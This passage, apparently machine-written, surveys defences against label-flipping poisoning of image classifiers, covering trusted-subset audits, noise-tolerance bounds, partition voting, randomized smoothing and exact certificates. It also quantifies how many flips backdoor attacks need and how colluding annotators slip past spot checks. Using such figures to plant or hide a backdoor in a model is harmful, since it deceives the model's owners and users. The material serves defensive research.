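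The kind of mistake can be more informative than the number of mistakes. In Dey and Islam's dog-to-cat attack, 23% of the images labelled "cat" were flips. An owner who notices two dogs among the "cats" could check 50 more images labelled "cat". About 11 or 12 would be flips, compared with one or two wrong labels at an ordinary 3% error rate. The owner would know that the "cat" labels need fixing, but not why they are wrong, since annotators who often confuse dogs and cats could produce the same result.

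Records of who supplied each label would help distinguish collusion from carelessness. If a few accounts gave the same wrong answer on the same clear photographs, collusion is a much better explanation. The checker also has to come from outside the pool of labellers, or the colluders may check their own work.

### What trusted labels are good for

Once someone reliable has checked and corrected a sample, the owner has a trusted subset, which is useful even if the check finds nothing suspicious.

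Owners can use a trusted subset to choose a defence's settings, as Paudice and colleagues did with k, or to decide when to stop training. They normally use a held-out part of the same dataset for this, but the attacker may have flipped labels there too, which is why Bissessur and colleagues call the assumption of a clean validation set unrealistic. A trusted subset can't test for a backdoor directly, since its photographs don't contain the trigger, but it can reveal a drop in accuracy within one class if it has enough images of that class. With only ten images per class, a fall from 90% to 77% is a difference of about one image.

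An auditor can also compare suspicious labels with trusted examples. In the pug dataset, 100 trusted photographs drawn at random would include about three pugs, all correctly labelled "dog". If the features come from a frozen encoder, a pug labelled "cat" should resemble those three more than any trusted cat, however many other pug labels the attacker has flipped. A rarer group might not appear in the trusted sample, and the comparison would then depend on whether its members look more like other dogs or like cats.

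An owner can test annotators by slipping trusted items into their work. This catches careless workers quickly, but a colluder who deliberately mislabels only 3% of images has a 54% chance of making no deliberate errors on 20 randomly chosen test items.

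## What can be guaranteed against any pattern of flips?

With enough data, a learner can overcome random label noise at any rate below one half. *Learning From Noisy Examples* (Angluin and Laird, 1988) proved this for two classes and a finite list of candidate rules, one of which is correct. The learner picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels.

If each label is wrong with probability η, independently of everything else, a rule that misclassifies a share d of inputs disagrees with a share η + d(1 − 2η) of the labels, as in the earlier two-class formula. The correct rule therefore disagrees with a share η, and any rule with an error of at least ε disagrees with at least ε(1 − 2η) more. Given enough examples, chance can't hide that gap. For N rules and a failure probability of δ, a standard bound on sampling error shows that

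2 ln(2N / δ) / (ε(1 − 2η))²

examples are enough. With a million rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.01, that is about 17,000 examples when 3% of the labels are wrong and about 380,000 when 40% are. The learner doesn't need to know the noise rate, only that it is below one half. Finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can take an infeasible amount of computation, however.

### Two rules that the data can't tell apart

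More data doesn't help in the same way if an attacker chooses which labels to flip. The set of 2,000 dogs and cats includes 60 pugs. Suppose only the labels indicate whether pugs count as dogs or cats. If the attacker picks 30 pugs at random and flips their labels (1.5% of the dataset), the learner gets 30 pugs labelled "dog" and 30 labelled "cat", whichever label is correct. A dataset ten times as large, with 600 pugs and 300 flips, would be no more informative about pugs.

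In general, take two rules that disagree on a share 2η of inputs, and let the attacker flip half of the labels there, which is a share η of the whole. The data then look the same whichever rule is true. Any prediction on a disputed input is wrong under one of the two rules, so

(error if the first rule is true) + (error if the second rule is true) ≥ 2η

and at least one of these errors is η or more. With 3% of the labels flipped, no learner can promise an error below 3%, however much data it has.

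A learner that guesses separately on each disputed input has an average error of η there in both cases. A model that treats all pugs alike gets every pug wrong in one of the cases, so its error in that case is 2η. This equals the earlier limit of 2ρB for a loss that counts errors, so the limit can't be improved in general for such models.

In an older theory, which Angluin and Laird trace to Leslie Valiant, the attacker has more power over each example but cannot choose which examples to corrupt. With probability β, the attacker replaces a training example, including its input, with anything. Sloan (1989), in *Computational Learning Theory*, reports that a learner can reach an error of ε only if β is below ε / (1 + ε), apart from trivial cases. The pug argument explains the formula. If the two rules disagree on a share ε of inputs, genuine examples with those inputs arrive at a rate of (1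 − β)ε. The attacker adds contradictory ones at a rate of β, and the labels balance when β = (1 − β)ε.

This attacker needs to control 4.8% of the examples to force a 5% error on a model that treats all examples in the disputed group alike. An attacker who picks which labels to flip needs only 2.5%, since each flip removes a correct label from the disputed group as well as adding a wrong one.

Learning also takes many more examples when the noise rate is just below the limit. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* shows that when the noise rate is below the limit by Δ, the learner needs at least on the order of ε/Δ² + D/Δ examples, where D measures how flexible the set of rules is. Halving Δ quadruples the first term.

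Sloan also studied an attacker who can change only labels, and only when a biased coin allows it, which happens with probability η. The learner can then tolerate any η below one half, as with random noise. Each example keeps its correct label with probability at least 1 − η, so a bad rule still disagrees with the labels noticeably more often than the correct rule does. If the attacker declines to flip a label, that only helps the learner. Assigning annotation work at random puts colluders in much the same position, because they can't choose which examples they label, and the η limit depends on that choice.

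When the learner has limited computing power, the comparison between random and chosen examples is less simple. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared attackers who can corrupt a random subset of examples with attackers who choose the subset. The results differed greatly between learners that must work for every distribution of inputs and learners built for one known distribution.

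### A vote among models trained on separate parts

The η limit concerns average error. An owner may instead want to know whether an attacker could have changed a particular prediction. A certificate proves that the prediction stays the same if the attacker flips no more than a stated number of labels.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) gets such certificates by voting. The method divides the training set into k disjoint parts, trains a model on each, and returns the class with the most votes. Each label is in only one part, so flipping it can affect only one model.

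Suppose that 250 models vote on a photograph, with 160 votes for "dog", 70 for "cat" and 20 for other classes. The worst that one flip can do is move a vote from "dog" to "cat", which narrows the lead by two. After 44 flips the vote is at least 116 to 114, so "dog" still wins. A 45th flip could make it 115 to 115. Levine and Feizi give ties to the class that comes first in the list, which in CIFAR-10 is "cat". The certificate is therefore 44 flips:

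certified flips = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

where t is 1 if the runner-up wins ties and 0 otherwise. If several classes could overtake the winner, the owner uses the one that gives the lowest number.

This argument doesn't require the owner to have clean labels. If the labels they received give a vote of 160 to 70, and an attacker had already flipped at most 44 of those labels, the original labels would have given the same answer, because restoring them takes at most 44 flips.

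The partition must not depend on the labels. Suppose the owner sorts the photographs by label, then by pixel values, and deals them out to the parts in turn. Changing one label from "truck" to "airplane" could move that photograph from near the end of the list to near the beginning. Nearly every other photograph would then shift by one place into a different part, so a single flip could change nearly all the models. Levine and Feizi sort by pixel values alone, so flipping labels can't change which photographs are in each part. They also fix the order of the examples and the random seeds, because otherwise a model's vote could change even when the labels in its part hadn't.

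The remaining problem is that each model has few labels. With 250 parts, CIFAR-10 provides 200 labels per model. But an attacker who can change only labels leaves the images trustworthy, so every model can use all 50,000 of them. Levine and Feizi first learn features from the images with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels, then train a simple linear classifier on each part. The "median" below is the number of flips at which half of all test images are still both correctly classified and certified:

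| Parts | Labels per part | Median certified flips | Accuracy of one model | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1,000 | 25 | 89.1% | 90.9% |
| 250 | 200 | 124 | 86.3% | 90.3% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 392 | 75.8% | 89.0% |

No certificate can exceed k/2 flips, since that many are enough to overturn even a unanimous vote. The first two medians are at or just below that limit, so the models vote almost unanimously on at least half of the test images. Going from 50 parts to 1,000 raises the median more than fifteenfold and lowers clean accuracy by about two points. That leaves accuracy roughly three points below that of an ordinary network, the ResNet-32 that Jha and colleagues trained on correct labels, which reached 92.4%. Training 1,000 of these classifiers took about five and a half hours on one graphics processor, not counting the time spent on the features.

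Much of the method's performance comes from being able to trust the images. Levine and Feizi also tested a version for attackers who can add or remove whole examples, in which each model is trained only on its own part of the data. With 50 parts, the median certificate was nine insertions or deletions, and clean accuracy was 70.2%.

On a two-class task, telling handwritten 1s from 7s, a specialised version of the vote certified every image it classified correctly, 95.5% of the total, against 5,952 flips out of 13,007 labels. Tolerating flips in almost half of the labels is consistent with the η limit, which applies only when two plausible rules disagree on a small share of inputs. If the images already fall into two clear groups, the labels need only show which group is which. The two possible answers then disagree on every image, so an attacker has to flip about half of the labels to make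 them indistinguishable.

Partitioning can help with the pugs for a similar reason. If an attacker flips all 60 pug labels and the owner uses 250 parts, at most 60 models train on a flipped label. The others, at least 190, train on no pugs and classify a pug by its resemblance to other dogs and cats. If their features place pugs near other dogs, the vote will probably be right. The disadvantage is that most of the models also train without examples of an unusual group that can't be recognised without its own correct labels.

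### Adding random flips on purpose

*Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing* (Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues, 2020) also uses a vote, but its models differ in their label noise instead of their data. If each training label is flipped at random with probability q before a model is trained, the model's prediction for a given input is also random. The final answer is the most probable prediction, and p is its probability.

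With two classes, an attacker who changes r labels also changes how likely each noisy set of labels is. The KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions, is

r(1 − 2q) log((1 − q) / q)

The winning answer can't change as long as this is at most −½ log(4p(1 − p)). Solving for r gives the certificate:

r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / (2(1 − 2q) log(q / (1 − q)))

Both logarithms are negative, so r is positive. A higher q makes each of the attacker's flips count for less, but it also makes the labels noisier and the vote closer. At q = 0.1, the certificates are:

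| Chance that the losing answer wins, 1 − p | Certified flips |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 6 |
| 10⁻⁵⁰ | 32 |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 65 |

Nobody can train enough models to measure a chance of 10⁻⁵⁰. Rosenfeld and colleagues instead use a model simple enough for them to bound that chance by calculation. They fit labels of 0 and 1 by least squares on fixed features, and the prediction for a new input is 1 if

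Σ α_i y_i ≥ 1/2

The weights α_i depend on the features but not on the labels. The random flips are independent, so a Chernoff bound, a standard limit on how far a sum of independent terms strays, gives the largest possible chance that the total lands on the wrong side of 1/2:

chance that the total is at most 1/2 ≤ the lowest value, over t > 0, of e^(t/2) × Π (average of e^(−tα_i y_i))

The averages are over the random flip of each label. On most of the datasets Rosenfeld and colleagues tried, the calculation takes about as long as an ordinary prediction, and it needs no repeated training. They also describe a tighter formula that certifies about twice as many flips for the same p but takes more work to prepare.

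On CIFAR-10, with q = 0.12 and SimCLR features, the smoothed model correctly classified half of the test images and certified those predictions against 175 flips. Certified accuracy stayed above 10%, the score for always naming the same class, up to 427 flips. On a set of 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish, an attacker could change over 99% of an undefended model's predictions with at most 23 flips each. The smoothed model correctly classified 81.3% of the test photographs and certified those predictions against at least 23 flips. Smoothing reduced clean accuracy more than the partition method did in one test. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the smoothed model reached 94.5%, compared with 99.1% for an undefended network.

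### Certificates that look inside the model

The voting certificate assumes that one flip is always enough to change a model's vote. When a part has 1,000 labels, this assumption is often far too pessimistic. An exact certificate gives the largest number of flips that a prediction can withstand.

Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024), in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning*, found one for extremely wide neural networks. With a suitable loss, training an infinitely wide network gives the same classifier as a support vector machine whose similarity measure is the network's neural tangent kernel, Q. Roughly, Q_ti measures how much a training step on example i changes the network's output for input t. With labels of +1 and −1, the prediction is the sign of

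Σ α_i y_i Q_ti

where training sets each weight α_i between 0 and a fixed limit C. Flipping labels changes the weights as well as the y_i. Sabanayagam and colleagues therefore write the conditions that trained weights must satisfy as constraints, and have a solver search all sets of flips within the budget for the one that pushes the prediction furthest in the wrong direction. If the sign survives the worst set, the certificate holds. Otherwise the solver has found an attack.

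This search is NP-hard, so it suits datasets with very few labels. One test used the two largest subjects in Cora ML, the collection of linked papers, with 20 training labels. A 5% budget therefore allowed one flip. With that budget, certified accuracy was 79.1% for the best graph network, 52.8% for another, and 22.7% for a network that ignored the links. With four flips allowed, the method could not certify any of the graph networks' predictions.

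Those figures are calculated as if the attacker could choose a new set of flips for every test paper, although the owner trains the model only once. Sabanayagam and colleagues also computed a collective certificate, which limits the attacker to one set of flips for the whole test sample. Under that limit, more than 40% of predictions stayed the same with four flips for each graph network they plotted. Certificates for individual inputs suit someone worried about one loan decision, but they can make an attack on a whole class look much easier than it is.

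A method from April 2026 scales to 50,000 labels. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* makes C so small that every α_i equals C, whatever the labels are. This happens when

C × (largest row total of |Q_ij|) ≤ 1

The prediction is then a weighted vote of the training labels, so the sorting attack described earlier finds the smallest set of flips that changes it. On CIFAR-10, a single model kept what the paper calls non-trivial certified accuracy up to 1,000 flips, or 2% of the labels. A vote among models trained on 1,000 separate parts of the data can't certify any prediction against more than 500 flips.

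The same paper combines exact certificates with partitioning. Suppose ten models vote 8 to 2 for "dog" over "cat", and "cat" wins ties. An attacker has to move three votes, so the usual certificate covers two flips. If it takes 20 flips to move any one model to "cat" and at least as many to move it elsewhere, the attacker needs 60 flips and the certificate covers 59. When some models take more flips to move than others, finding the combination of votes that takes the fewest flips is a version of the knapsack problem that an algorithm can solve quickly. With more than two classes, the exact number of flips needed to move a model to a given class is hard to compute, so the paper calculates close upper and lower limits for each model and class.

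With one type of strongly regularised model, the median certificate on CIFAR-10 was 219 flips with ten parts and 173 with 1,000. On handwritten digits, it was 356 with 12 parts and 82 with 1,200. The paper concludes that strong guarantees don't require heavy partitioning. That seems right for these models, but Levine and Feizi reached a median of 392 on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 parts and a different classifier. Their median was also stricter, because it included all test images, while the newer paper's includes only those classified correctly. The best number of parts evidently depends on the model, and the newer method did better with more parts when regularisation was weak.

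The neural network in the CIFAR-10 results is infinitely wide, with one hidden layer and no non-linear step, and is applied to SimCLR features. This makes it much closer to a linear classifier than to a ResNet-32 trained from scratch. Networks of finite width match the theory only approximately, though the difference shrinks as the width grows. The paper describes clean accuracy as competitive despite the small C. Certifying one CIFAR-10 image took about five seconds with 50 parts and just under two minutes with 500.

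### Certified flips and successful backdoors

The vote certifies a median of 392 flips on CIFAR-10, or 0.8% of the labels. FLIP's backdoor worked 55% of the time with 300 flips and 87% with 500, while the attack by Xu and colleagues needed only 45. The certificates therefore cover enough flips for a real backdoor, but not the 1,500 in the running example. Certifying 1,500 flips by vote alone would take at least 3,000 parts with about 17 labels each, and models trained on 50 labels were already down to 76% accuracy.

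An attack that flips more labels than the certificate covers won't necessarily succeed. FLIP's figures come from ordinary networks trained from scratch, whereas the certified models train only a simple classifier on features that the flipped labels didn't influence. FLIP was also much weaker when Jha and colleagues trained only the last layer of a pretrained model. A backdoor also has to work on many images with one set of flips, while these certificates allow a different set of flips for each image.

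Levine and Feizi's theorem holds for any input on which the owner counts the votes, including one the attacker has altered with a trigger. If a photograph of a truck with a trigger gets 620 votes for "truck" and 310 for "deer", with ties going to "deer", the certificate is 154 flips, so a backdoor planted with 45 flips can't have decided that answer.

But the published medians are for ordinary test images. A trigger might make the vote closer even when every training label is correct, particularly if it changes the whole photograph, as the one by Xu and colleagues does. An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't check this in advance, but they can count the votes on each input as it arrives and withhold any answer whose certificate is below the number of flips they are worried about. If the attacker flips no more labels than that, every answer the owner releases is the one the original labels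 would have produced, even if the input contains the trigger. An attacker could still cause many answers to be withheld.

The certificate guarantees only that the prediction is the same as it would be with the original labels, not that it is correct. If a trigger makes a model trained on correct labels mistake a truck for a deer, a unanimous vote for "deer" can still be certified.
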